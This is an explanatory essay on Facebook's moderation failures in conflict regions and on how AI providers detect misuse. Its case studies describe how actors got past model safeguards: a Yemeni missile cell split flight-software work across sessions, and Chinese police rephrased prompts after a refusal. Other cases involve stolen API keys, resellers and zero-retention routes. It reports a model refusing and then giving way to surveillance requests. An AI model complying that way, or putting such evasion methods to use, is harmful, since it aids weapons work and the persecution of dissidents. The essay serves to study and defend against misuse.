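# What moderation failures in conflict regions teach AI providers about detecting misuse

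## Three conflicts and the investigations that followed

Content moderation is deciding which social media posts break a platform's rules and what to do about them. AI providers, the companies that offer AI models to users or to other businesses, do a related job called abuse monitoring, which means looking for people who use the models in ways the rules forbid. Social media platforms have a longer record of this kind of work, and much of what outsiders know about how it fails comes from conflict regions, where armed conflict or mass violence is under way, recent or a serious risk. Facebook is the main case. Its moderation failed in Myanmar in the years up to 2018, in Ethiopia during the war of 2020 to 2022, and in Israel and Palestine in May 2021. The company renamed itself Meta in 2021, so older sources call it Facebook.

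### How a post gets removed

Another user may report a post that gives a man's photograph and home address and calls him a traitor, or a program may flag it before anybody complains. The program is usually a classifier, which scores how likely each post is to break a given rule and passes on those that score above a set threshold. A human reviewer then checks the post against the platform's written rules. If it breaks them, the platform can delete it, show it to fewer people, suspend the account or, where someone is in physical danger, tell the police. The author can appeal, and sometimes so can the person whose report the platform turned down. Hard cases go to someone in the company with more authority or knowledge, a step called escalation. At Facebook in 2018, some went as far as the chief executive, according to BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), a review of the company's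 role in Myanmar by a non-profit that advises businesses on human rights.

Moderation can fail through under-enforcement, which leaves up posts the rules forbid, or over-enforcement, which acts against posts they allow. Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts break the rule against hate speech. With a high threshold, a classifier might flag 40 posts and be right about 36. Its precision, the share of flagged posts that break the rule, is 90%, but its recall, the share of rule-breaking posts that it flags, is only 36%. With a lower threshold, it might flag 160 posts and be right about 80. Recall rises to 80%, but precision drops to 50%, so half of the flagged posts don't break the rule. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, a company needs a classifier that is more accurate in the language of the posts, or reviewers who understand it better.

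Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) tests the whole sequence. The group found 232 Facebook posts that it judged serious enough for international law to allow or require their restriction. It watched each for a month, reported those still up, and appealed when Facebook rejected the reports. More than half the posts disappeared before the group reported them. Its reports and appeals led to the removal of few of the others, and over a third of the original posts stayed public. The figures cover only posts the group could find, not all hate speech in the country, and some users may have deleted their own posts. Still, user reports, the step outsiders depend on, had very little effect in this test.

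### Myanmar

The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim minority in Rakhine State, in western Myanmar, and most of them have no citizenship. Myanmar came online very fast. In 2009 less than 1% of its people had a smartphone or the internet at home. By 2018, BSR reported, about 20 million used Facebook, as many as used the internet, and most phones came with the app installed. Local organisations had been raising concerns with Facebook since 2012, when two waves of violence hit Rakhine. On 25 August 2017 a Rohingya armed group attacked a military base and up to 30 security posts, killing twelve members of the security forces. Within hours the army began what the authorities called "clearance operations", which spread to hundreds of villages. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission on Myanmar* (2018) treats an estimate of up to 10,000 dead as conservative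 and says nearly 725,000 people fled to Bangladesh.

Hateful posts described the Rohingya as terrorists, as illegal immigrants and as a people whose birth rate threatened everyone else. Amnesty International, which campaigns for human rights, cites a post from 2013 that urged readers to fight them the way Hitler fought the Jews; journalists at Reuters found it years later. Senior General Min Aung Hlaing, the army's commander, used Facebook at the height of the operations to call the "Bengali problem" an "unfinished job". ("Bengali" is the word by which the army denies that the Rohingya belong in Myanmar.)

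The army also posted covertly. *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024), by the UN's Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), which collects evidence for courts, covers 43 pages from the second half of 2017. Most had no visible tie to the military, and some offered celebrity news and popular culture. Investigators found 10,485 items of hate speech on the pages, according to Prothom Alo's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech*. The same material often appeared on several pages, sometimes within minutes, according to Dawn (2024). A reviewer who judged each post separately could have missed the network even after reading every item.

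Facebook had no staff in Myanmar and did little until 2018. The Intercept's *Facebook brushed off the UN five separate times over calls for murder* (2018) drew on the UN mission's detailed findings about how the company handled calls to kill a human rights worker. In August 2018, a year after the army's operations began, the company removed 18 accounts and 52 pages and banned 20 people and organisations, including Min Aung Hlaing and the army's television network. Its reasons included both the hateful content and the covert pages.

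That year, two bodies with very different standing examined Facebook's role in Myanmar. The UN mission consisted of three experts appointed by the president of the Human Rights Council. Myanmar never answered their requests to enter the country, so they relied on 875 interviews with victims and witnesses, satellite images and authenticated documents. Their standard of proof was "reasonable grounds", which is enough to call for a prosecution but not enough for a criminal conviction. They called for named generals to be investigated for genocide. In the one paragraph of their report about Facebook, they called the company's response "slow and ineffective", though improved in recent months. They also regretted that Facebook could not give them hate speech figures for Myanmar alone, which outsiders would need to judge its response.

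Facebook paid for the BSR review, but BSR kept editorial control. BSR staff visited Myanmar twice, consulted around 60 people there and interviewed Facebook employees. BSR had access that the UN mission lacked, but it relied partly on what Facebook told it, and it said its work was not an audit. The people it met mostly accepted Facebook's written rules but complained about enforcement.

Facebook's reply, *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar* (Warofka, 2018), summarised BSR as finding that the company had not done enough before 2018, and agreed that it "can and should do more". Warofka, a product policy manager, also offered evidence of progress. Of the posts in Myanmar on which Facebook acted for hate speech, it had found 63% itself in the third quarter of 2018, up from 13% at the end of 2017. This figure does not measure recall, the share of all hateful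 posts that Facebook caught, so a company that missed nine hateful posts in ten could still truthfully report 63%.

In November 2026 the International Court of Justice, the UN court that hears disputes between states, found by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide in 2017. Its judgment, *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), includes a section on the army's Facebook network. The judges counted anti-Rohingya hate speech among the signs of intent to destroy the group (deHahn, *International Court of Justice's judgment on Myanmar's genocide of Rohingya people*, 2026). But they held by 14 votes to one that Myanmar had not directly and publicly incited private persons to commit genocide (*The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, 2026). The six dissenters accepted that the army had committed serious violations and doubted only that genocide was the sole reasonable explanation. Myanmar's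 government called the ruling unfair (AFP, *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair*, 2026). Because the case was between two states, the court did not rule on Facebook's own responsibility.

### Northern Ethiopia

In November 2020, a two-year war broke out between Ethiopia's federal forces and the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF), and other armed groups joined in. Facebook had a warning earlier that year, when the Oromo singer Hachalu Hundessa was assassinated. Calls for violence spread on the site almost at once, and at least 150 people died in the riots. Caroline Allen's *Facebook's Content Moderation Failures in Ethiopia*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that the company translated its rules into Amharic and Oromo only after this violence, and didn't class Ethiopia as a country at risk until 2021, when the war was under way. In October 2021,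 an activist with more than 120,000 followers called on patriots to rid themselves of their Tigrayan neighbours. People shared his post over 900 times before Facebook took it down, and copies stayed up.

The best-documented case is the killing of Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor in Bahir Dar. Amnesty International published an account by his son, Abrham Meareg. On 9 and 10 October 2021, a Facebook page with 50,000 followers posted the professor's picture and home address and accused him of corruption and of supporting the TPLF. The son reported the posts several times through Facebook's tools. On 3 November, more than three weeks after the posts appeared, gunmen followed the professor home from the university and shot him at his gate. Facebook wrote on 11 November to say that the posts broke its rules and that it had removed them. Witnesses told the son that the killers repeated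 the accusations in the posts, and the Ethiopian Human Rights Commission's local office corroborated the witnesses' accounts.

Amnesty's report, *A death sentence for my father*, focuses on the case and also draws on interviews and internal company documents. Amnesty writes as an advocate that wants Meta to change its business and compensate victims, and Meta disputed its findings. The internal documents are a different kind of evidence because staff wrote them for colleagues. Frances Haugen, a former employee, released them in 2021. In one from 2020, an author warned that "current mitigation strategies are not enough" in Ethiopia, a country the company itself rated as at high risk of violence. The documents are good evidence of what some employees knew and when. They are weaker evidence of what the company as a whole believed, because a memo may reflect only one person's view and outsiders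 see only the papers Haugen took.

### Israel and Palestine

In May 2021, protests over the threatened eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem, and police raids at the al-Aqsa mosque, grew into an eleven-day war between Israel and Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza. People used Meta's platforms, Facebook and Instagram, to show what was happening and to protest, and some used them to threaten and incite. In Myanmar and Ethiopia the main complaint had been that hateful posts stayed up, but this time Palestinian users also complained that Meta was deleting legitimate posts and restricting their accounts.

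Meta again hired BSR, which published its review in September 2022, sixteen months after the crisis (BSR, 2022). The review's stated purpose was to give Meta recommendations it could use, and like the Myanmar review, it was not an inquiry into liability. BSR found over-enforcement in Arabic and under-enforcement in Hebrew, so Meta made both kinds of error in the same crisis, at the expense of different people.

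### What the posts caused

None of these investigators measured how much of the violence would have happened without Facebook. Marzuki Darusman, who chaired the UN mission, told reporters in March 2018 that social media had played a "determining role" in Myanmar (Reuters, *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis*, 2018). The mission's written report that September was more careful, saying that the extent to which posts had led to real discrimination and violence "must be independently and thoroughly examined". BSR wrote that posts "have been linked to offline violence" but that the relationship is "not fully understood". Amnesty holds that Meta contributed to abuses in both Myanmar and Ethiopia.

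Part of this dispute is about terms with legal consequences. BSR worked from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, the usual standard for corporate conduct, under which a company may cause a harm, contribute to it, or merely be linked to it through its products. A company that contributes to a harm must stop doing so, while one that is only linked must decide what to do based on how severe the abuse is and how much influence it has. BSR judged that Facebook was linked to incitement and hate speech in Myanmar because users wrote the posts and broke the company's rules by doing so. It did find that Facebook contributes to a harm when it removes permitted posts by mistake. Amnesty focuses on how Facebook's software ranks posts and determines who sees them. It argues, largely from the Haugen documents, that the ranking favours inflammatory material because it keeps people engaged,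 and that a redesign in 2018 did not fix this. If that is right, Facebook was more than linked to the harm, and Amnesty concludes that Meta owes the victims a remedy. Abrham Meareg is suing in Kenya's High Court on similar grounds, and Rohingya refugees sued the company for $150 billion in 2021.

The central question is amplification, which outsiders have not been able to test properly. Human Rights Myanmar spent months trying to measure it and gave up because platforms release too little data. Amnesty's documentary evidence is serious, but it shows a general tendency in the ranking, not how many people saw a particular post because of it. The Meareg case comes closest in the record to a causal chain, with a named target, a published address and killers who repeated the accusations. But the professor had lived among his neighbours for decades, and his killers may not have needed Facebook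 to find him.

A moderation team can act without settling any of this. *Beyond Hate Speech and Misinformation* (2024), an article on Facebook and the Rohingya genocide, criticises most accounts for looking only at content about the victims, when other content and conduct may also help to cause violence. It still argues that hateful content warrants action whatever its causal effect. The professor's son asked for the removal of two posts that broke Facebook's own rules, and granting his request did not require a theory of what causes genocide.

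The record does support three questions about the company's ability to detect abuse and act on it. The first is which languages its classifiers and reviewers could read. Late in 2021, Facebook still had no hate speech classifier for Ethiopia. The second is which of its decision-makers knew the place well enough to recognise a slur, or a celebrity page that belonged to an army. One person BSR consulted said that reviewers need to "live and breathe Myanmar". The third is who had both the authority and the time to act on a warning, whether it came from a UN official or from a son reporting posts about his father.

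## How AI providers find misuse and what they can see

Abrham Meareg could report the posts about his father because they were public. If their author had first drafted them with a chatbot, only the company running the model could have seen the drafts. Most of what an AI provider has to check is private in this way, so neighbours and local organisations can't see it and report it. The provider has to find most misuse itself, often before it has had any effect in the world.

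OpenAI and Anthropic have both published accounts of how they find misuse. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the routine checks on ChatGPT. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse of the company's Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. It comes from Anthropic's threat intelligence team, whose job is to work out who is behind a misuse, how they operate and what else they control. Both companies are describing their own work, and Anthropic picked the cases it found most notable and novel. Neither document gives a figure for recall, the share of misuse that was caught, so readers learn very little about how much the checks missed.

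### The steps of detection

When someone opens an account, the provider uses their email address, phone number, payment details and the country indicated by their internet address to decide whether to accept them. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran. If an account later shows signs of resale or of use from one of those countries, the company can demand proof of identity and ban anyone who fails to give it. People who make an effort can get past these checks. One report describes how staff of three Iranian state-linked propaganda bodies registered with foreign phone numbers and hid their location. They then named their cities, employers and jobs while talking to Claude, which helped investigators tie the accounts to the institutions. Identity checks can be evaded too. A criminal group in the same report had automated its way through those used by exchanges and online marketplaces.

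Once a user has access, the model can answer a request, refuse it or help with part of it. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse instructions or planning that could enable violence, but to discuss violence as news, history or fiction. How well this works depends on how obvious the request's harmful purpose is. An Iranian actor used free Claude accounts to build software for spying on people inside Iran. Claude refused nine in ten of the openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the actor split the job into small, ordinary-looking tasks. A refusal also doesn't stop the user from working elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user also had it edit status reports, which suggested that the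 campaign had gone ahead without its help in planning.

Classifiers run alongside the model and check both requests and answers, and the system blocks a suspect exchange or flags it for review. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists other automated tools that do similar work, including blocklists and hash-matching, which recognises copies of known files. A blocked request can also lead to further findings if the provider investigates it. In May 2026 an Anthropic classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for a project to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity. The classifier had stopped every related exchange, but Anthropic investigated anyway. It found that the request would normally have come through a service that dozens of life scientists were using in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude.

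Classifiers do badly when harmful and legitimate requests look the same. A procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to buy goods with both military and civilian uses through third countries, and each price enquiry, tender document and supplier search looked ordinary on its own. In two research projects on toxins, Anthropic's biological classifier let nearly all the work through by design, because it is meant to keep novices from getting known weapons. Anthropic concluded that in fields like this a classifier can't reliably tell what a user intends.

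Some misuse shows up only when the provider looks back over many exchanges. A Chinese app studio advertised dating apps as fully human but ran more than 4,700 AI personas on them, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Each exchange looked like ordinary role-play. Anthropic also gives the example of users who send hundreds of slightly different versions of a request in the hope that one gets through. To find such misuse, providers analyse stored requests and answers, along with records of how accounts behave, for patterns and groups of linked accounts. Much of the evidence is behavioural, such as timing, reused templates or shared infrastructure, and doesn't depend on what anybody wrote. In October 2025, Gizmodo quoted OpenAI as concentrating on "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions".

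Providers can only analyze the data they have kept, and the analysis also turns up a lot of innocent work. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

A person then has to decide what a flag means. At OpenAI, trained reviewers read the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or escalate. Threat intelligence investigators go further and try to name the people responsible, combining the conversations with account records and public sources. They also state how confident they are in their conclusions. Anthropic, for example, had medium confidence that a contractor, rather than a government office, ran one Chinese operation that monitored dissidents. Much of the evidence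 is what users typed, which may be untrue. OpenAI banned a romance scam network whose messages suggested it was targeting hundreds of people at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, but it couldn't verify either claim. Investigators also depend on leads. Outside tips led Anthropic to two of the nine influence operations in its report, which are efforts to shape opinion while hiding who is behind them.

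Providers usually respond to misuse with a ban. OpenAI disables the account, bans the user's other accounts and tries to stop them from opening new ones, but determined users come back. The operator of the chikungunya service regained access to Claude within days of Anthropic's ban, and within weeks was working from consumer subscriptions under new identities. When Anthropic shut down nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that the Chinese company Alibaba was using to copy Claude's abilities, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts.

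Providers also pass on indicators, such as web domains, internet addresses and account names, that let others recognise the same actor. In the dating-app case, Anthropic gave details of the storefronts to Apple and Google, and alerted other AI companies whose models the actor had also used. Indicators go out of date when the actor changes them, and they have no effect unless the recipient acts on them.

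### A weapons programme in Yemen

Yemen has been at war since 2014. A small cell in the north of the country used Claude to work on missiles, and Anthropic doesn't say which armed force, if any, the cell served. It had three programmes: a guided rocket, a multi-stage ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic design. All three needed software to steer and stabilise a vehicle in flight, and the cell used Claude in place of the engineers who would normally write it. Its members ran several copies at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third checking the code.

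Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests but let others through. The users hid what the software was for and spread the work over many sessions so that no single session showed the whole aim. Flight software has many civilian uses, so a classifier that judges one exchange at a time has little evidence of misuse when the user doesn't mention the warhead.

The cell then test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the users asked Claude to help work out why. Anthropic says it found the cell through its internal investigations into suspected weapons development. It banned the accounts and passed information to public and private partners. By the time the cell lost access, it had already built a simulation toolkit that works offline without Claude.

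Anthropic found no evidence that the cell had fielded a working weapon, but acknowledges that it had a limited view of the wider programme. It doesn't report how many requests got through, how long the accounts were active or what first drew attention to them. Without those facts, outsiders can't tell which step of detection worked or how late it happened. The blocked requests are the obvious place to look for an earlier warning. A group that is repeatedly blocked on the same subject warrants a review of all its activity. Anthropic sometimes does such a review on much weaker evidence, as it did in the chikungunya investigation.

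Even so, a platform would probably have seen nothing, because the cell had no reason to publish. Governments, UN panels and outside investigators have usually uncovered programmes like this from public sources and recovered hardware, after someone has built or used the weapon.

### Police and security offices in China

The misuse in Yemen was disguised. Some Chinese officials made little effort to hide their purpose, and the safeguards still failed. Anthropic banned a cluster of accounts behind three operations for "stability maintenance," the Chinese party-state's term for suppressing unrest and dissent. It linked the operations to city-level police and state security bodies.

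In one operation, a cyber police unit automated its monitoring of public opinion. Claude helped it query a government surveillance database and write daily reports on politically sensitive incidents, and the unit also tracked a prominent dissident's account overseas. In another, a user at a police academy asked Claude to turn source material into a weekly stability maintenance report. Claude refused, but the user tried different prompts and got working guidance that named ten private citizens for "control", which covers stopping people from filing complaints against officials, coercive summonses and close monitoring of their movements. In the third, a local state security bureau produced daily briefings on activists abroad. It asked for the route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver and the venues of Uyghur cultural events in Turkey. It also wrote a manual so that colleagues could do the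 same, with a prompt telling Claude to act as an intelligence analyst for the state.

Anthropic admits that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly in these cases". In one case Claude refused and then gave way, and in another it complied over many sessions without any intervention. These failures need different fixes. In the first case, the refusal was on record, so a monitoring system could have watched the account for a second attempt. The second case had no refusal to act on, and summarising news in a fixed format is among the most common things people ask a model to do. The signs of misuse were the daily repetition, the government template and the official vocabulary, and a reviewer would need to know what "control" means in a Chinese police document. Anthropic also found that two of the three operations had connected through the same commercial relay server, a link that could be found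 without reading any conversations.

Two Iranian security units got past the safeguards in a similar way. Claude refused explicit requests to profile people or write propaganda, but the safeguards let through many requests to build surveillance software. One of the resulting tools was a browser extension that was disguised as a prayer-times utility and collected the identities of social media users. The units ran 16 Claude accounts, and one unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a year. In both countries, the safeguards caught requests that named the harm more readily than requests for technical or clerical work that led to it.

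### Before and after publication

Some of the tools platforms use don't carry over to AI providers. When an extremist video circulates again, a platform can match it against a shared list of digital fingerprints. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body, held more than 2.3 million fingerprints in early 2024, covering 408,000 separate images, videos and texts, according to *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026). Text that a model has just written has no earlier copy to match. Fingerprints are also of limited use against hate speech, because people keep rewording it, so platforms rely mostly on classifiers and user reports to find it. AI providers have classifiers too, but they get few reports. OpenAI accepts reports from the public, but people can only report what they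 have seen.

A provider can, however, see how an operation is prepared. The Iranian propaganda bodies used Claude to write campaign plans and doctrine manuals, invent personas and build databases of targets, none of which a platform would receive. A provider may also see connections that an operation hides from the public. If one team had written the posts for the Myanmar army's covert pages through a single AI account, that account's history would have linked the pages. Anthropic similarly traced about 70 apparently independent news sites to one account.

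Anthropic can't see what happens to material after it leaves Claude, so its investigators search public sources and use data from other companies. The actors' own figures are less reliable. A Turkish firm that sold election manipulation in Malaysia had a dashboard showing millions of views for one official's account, but Anthropic couldn't confirm them. OpenAI found that some posts from a single AI-written batch drew tens of thousands of views while others drew almost none. The popularity of the accounts that posted them, which platforms know and AI providers don't, seemed to matter more than the text.

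Anthropic rates the reach of influence operations on the Breakout Scale, a six-category framework from the Brookings Institution. In Category One, the content stays within one community on one platform. Ratings rise as content spreads across platforms and to a wider public, and Anthropic says that a rating above Category Three would need evidence of broad public attention or an effect on policy. Of the nine influence operations it describes, Anthropic put one in Category One, three in Category Two, three in Category Three and one in Category Four. A radio station in the Central African Republic carried material from the Category Four operation. Anthropic did not rate the ninth operation, in which Russian state-media staff used Claude for work that went out partly through established broadcasters.

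The low ratings fit Anthropic's suggestion that it often stops operations before they find an audience. They would also fit operations that would never have found one, and the scale can't distinguish between these explanations. It also isn't always clear how Anthropic applied the scale. Anthropic rated the Malaysian network a Two and a Bangladeshi one a Three, although both used several platforms and it found no sign that either had reached people beyond its own accounts and channels.

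The scale has a more serious problem in conflict regions because it measures how far content travels. The posts about Meareg Amare, which appeared on one Facebook page, would rank near the bottom. A team that used the scale to prioritize cases would put a post giving someone's home address below a state broadcaster's slogans. Anthropic uses it only to describe operations it has already stopped, which is a sensible limit.

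### When the provider keeps no record

Every step after the classifiers needs stored data, but some customers have arranged for the provider to keep none. Under zero data retention, a provider discards a business customer's requests and answers once it has processed them. Companies that handle medical, legal or financial records often want this because they have duties of confidentiality. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the existing safety systems for such customers judge each interaction separately, so they can miss work split over many sessions. The chikungunya service ran traffic through partners with zero data retention, and its users still reached Claude this way after Anthropic had banned the accounts it found.

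Anthropic responded by requiring 30 days' data retention for its most capable models, which it calls "Covered Models", starting with Claude Fable 5. Its reason is that some misuse becomes detectable only across many requests. *API and data retention* extends the rule to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 unless Anthropic expressly authorises an exception. The rule also applies to customers who buy through a cloud company. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, blocks Fable 5 until the customer agrees to let it keep data and share them with Anthropic. But apart from one case of illicit copying, the misuse in Anthropic's own report took place on its less capable models. Anthropic attributes some of this to stronger safeguards on the newer models, which pushed a researcher working on bird flu towards weaker ones. Even so, the retention rule covers few of the models on which Anthropic has caught misuse.

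OpenAI took another approach, which Axios reported in August in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Its Private Safety Processing lets automated systems look for patterns across a customer's stored interactions, while OpenAI's staff see only a limited signal. Anthropic then announced a similar system, with a phased release, in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The arrangements differ in who holds the evidence and who can read it. The first row below comes from OpenAI's published data rules for developers.

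| Arrangement | Where requests and answers stay | Who can read a flagged exchange |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's default for developers | OpenAI's logs, normally for up to 30 days | OpenAI's reviewers |
| OpenAI, zero data retention | Nowhere, once OpenAI has processed them | Nobody at OpenAI |
| OpenAI, zero retention with Private Safety Processing | Storage that the customer controls | The customer; OpenAI learns the type and severity of the alert |
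| Anthropic's Covered Models | Anthropic, for 30 days | Anthropic's reviewers |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer's own cloud account, if it chooses | The customer's reviewers |

OpenAI keeps images for manual review if they may show child sexual abuse, regardless of the customer's retention arrangement. It also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models, after written notice, to investigate or prevent severe risks.

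Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the customer now has to provide the staff to review alerts. That makes sense if a thief is using the customer's account, because the customer is the victim and knows its own staff, but less sense if the culprit is the customer or somebody it serves, as with the partners that carried the chikungunya traffic. Reviewers who know their own business may also know nothing about an armed group in a country where it has a branch. OpenAI at least receives enough information to ban an account, though it must decide without reading the evidence unless the customer hands it over. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an OpenAI engineer who works on this infrastructure, lists appeals among its unsolved challenges.

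It is also unclear how long providers should keep data. Anthropic argues that it needs data for "a meaningful period of time", but Help Net Security notes that Anthropic doesn't justify 30 days in particular. None of the published cases shows what a shorter or longer retention period would have caught. If a project lasts for months, as weapons development usually does, its early records could be deleted before it ends unless an early flag led someone to keep them.

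### Resellers, stolen keys and several models

A provider with full logs can still be wrong about who is using the model. Resellers buy access under false identities and sell it on, often to people in countries the provider doesn't serve. Anthropic investigated one account over research on the virus family that includes smallpox and found that it was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Because such an account's history mixes several people's work, a pattern in it may not reflect what any one of them was doing, and banning the account cuts off all of them.

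Some of those people don't know which model they are using. The Chinese company Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as coming from its Kimi model. One customer, whom Anthropic judged likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, had uploaded camera data from Chengdu to find out whether a particular person was behaving abnormally. Anthropic could see the surveillance, but the account belonged to a relay and the customer could switch to another model.

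Misuse is even harder to detect when it comes through stolen API keys, the codes that identify a customer's software to the provider. A French-speaking hacker ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media entirely on stolen keys, and mixed the traffic with that of the keys' rightful owners. To the provider, this looks like an established customer with a good payment record. Sign-up checks don't help, because an honest company passed them long ago. The most likely sign of theft is a change in how the account is used, which a provider can notice only if it has a record of earlier use. Anthropic says that thieves took the keys in these cases from its customers' systems and never broke into its own.

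When an operation uses several models, each provider sees only part of it. The dating-app studio used Claude for the conversations, another company's model to suggest replies to its human workers, and a third to produce the pictures. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write instructions for video, apparently for use with other companies' models. Providers can combine what they see by sharing indicators, but no provider sees what people do with a model on their own machines. The Chinese law enforcement effort against Japan's prime minister used models that its operators ran themselves. It involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and OpenAI learned its scale because one participant wanted help editing the progress reports.

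## Deciding which countries get staff and tools

Companies don't monitor every country equally closely. They have to decide where to assign reviewers and classifiers, and platforms were making that choice years before AI providers were. Facebook's decisions are the best documented, because it published some figures on Myanmar and the documents Frances Haugen disclosed include its rankings of other countries.

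### Reviewers and users in Myanmar

In 2014 Facebook had one content reviewer who spoke Burmese, a contractor in Dublin, according to Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar*. By 2015 it had about four, in Dublin and Manila, for 7.3 million active users. Other reviewers in Manila handled posts from Myanmar in English. One person who worked there told Reuters that when reviewers couldn't read a suspected hate post, they answered "I don't know the language" and left the problem to Facebook.

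Facebook hired Myanmar-language reviewers faster in 2018. Su (2018) reported in *Update on Myanmar* that the company had over 60 that June and promised at least 100 by the end of the year. Warofka reported that there were 99 by November. With about 20 million users in the country, Facebook went from about one reviewer for every 330,000 users to one for every 200,000 within five months.

Detection seemed to improve even faster. Facebook itself found 52% of the hate speech it removed in Myanmar in the second quarter of 2018, up from 13% in the last quarter of 2017. These percentages, like the 63% for the third quarter of 2018, leave out the hate speech Facebook missed. They also depend on how many posts users report, and Su wrote that users rarely reported posts in Burmese. Suppose software finds 130 of the posts Facebook removes and user reports lead to the other 870, so the software's share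 is 13%. That share would rise to 52% if the software found 940 posts and user reports still led to 870, but also if the software still found 130 and user reports led to only 120. Su gave no totals that would show which was closer to what happened. Warofka gave a total for the third quarter, when Facebook acted on about 64,000 items, about 40,000 of which it had found itself.

The number of users per reviewer can mislead too. In November 2021, the South African outlet The Continent calculated that Facebook had one moderator for roughly every 64,000 Ethiopians, according to International Crisis Group's *What Facebook Does (and Doesn’t) Have to Do with Ethiopia’s Ethnic Violence* (2023). That looks better than Myanmar's ratio in 2018, but Facebook's software couldn't adequately detect hate speech in Amharic or Oromo, the country's most widely used languages. Sources close to Meta also told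 Crisis Group that the company didn't hire moderators who knew at least two Ethiopian languages until 2022, the last year of the war.

### Facebook's country tiers

In October 2021 a group of news organisations published stories based on Haugen's documents. Platformer's *The tier list* described a meeting at the end of 2019 at which Facebook staff planned protection for the coming year's elections and sorted the world's countries into four tiers.

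| Tier | Countries | What they got |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Brazil, India, United States | "War rooms" that monitored the network continuously, dashboards of activity, warnings to local election officials |
| One | Germany, Indonesia, Iran, Israel, Italy | Similar support, with fewer resources for enforcing the rules and alerts only around the election |
| Two | 22 countries | No war rooms |
| Three | The rest of the world | Staff looked at election posts only if moderators escalated them |

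Miranda Sissons, Facebook's director of human rights policy, defended this way of allocating resources, telling Platformer that it followed the UN Guiding Principles, under which companies should put the most severe harms first. Sissons also pointed out that the UN has only six official languages, while Facebook had native speakers moderating posts in more than 70.

Facebook ranked countries by their risk of violence and reviewed the ranking every six months, according to *Our Approach to Maintaining a Safe Online Environment in Countries at Risk* (Sissons and Isaac, 2021). Staff assessed long-term conditions using more than 60 sources, such as the Uppsala Conflict Data Program and the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's Early Warning Project. They also considered how central Facebook's products were to a country and what was happening there at the time, such as an election or an outbreak of violence.

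A high rank did not guarantee the tools to go with it. In 2020, Platformer reported, Myanmar, Pakistan and Ethiopia were in the highest risk group, and Facebook had no misinformation classifier for any of them. In December 2020 an effort to place language experts had succeeded in six of ten "tier one" countries and in no tier-two country. (The election list had only five countries in tier one, so these tiers probably belong to the risk ranking.)

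Ethiopia is an example of the gap between rank and resources. International Crisis Group, citing the leaks, says the country ranked high by early 2020, which fits Platformer's account. That is earlier than the 2021 date in Caroline Allen's article, and it means Facebook saw the danger before the war but was slow to act. Crisis Group says work on detecting harmful posts in Amharic and Oromo began only at the end of 2020. Facebook staff estimated in an internal note that a hate speech classifier typically took a year to build once a country became a priority. If work had started when Ethiopia entered the top group, Facebook could have had a classifier by early 2021, months before the posts about Meareg Amare appeared.

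The same note explains some of the delay. The employees who wrote it had recently been asked to "firefight" an election in India, clashes in Bangladesh and protests in Pakistan. They proposed building classifiers for countries with continuing violence and using quicker tools where the violence was temporary. Money was also short. In 2019 another employee wrote that Facebook was exceeding its budget for outside moderators and would have to cut capacity. Yet 84% of the company's work against misinformation went to the United States and 16% to the rest of the world, according to an internal summary from 2020 reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021).

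Facebook responded to sudden crises with temporary teams that could run for up to a few months. A source familiar with the approach told International Crisis Group that it risked mobilising people only when it was already too late. A temporary team can move reviewers. It can also lower the threshold at which software limits a post's reach, as Sissons and Isaac described Facebook doing in India, Myanmar and Ethiopia. Lowering the threshold takes little time, but it requires a classifier that works in the language of the posts.

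### Cuts since 2025

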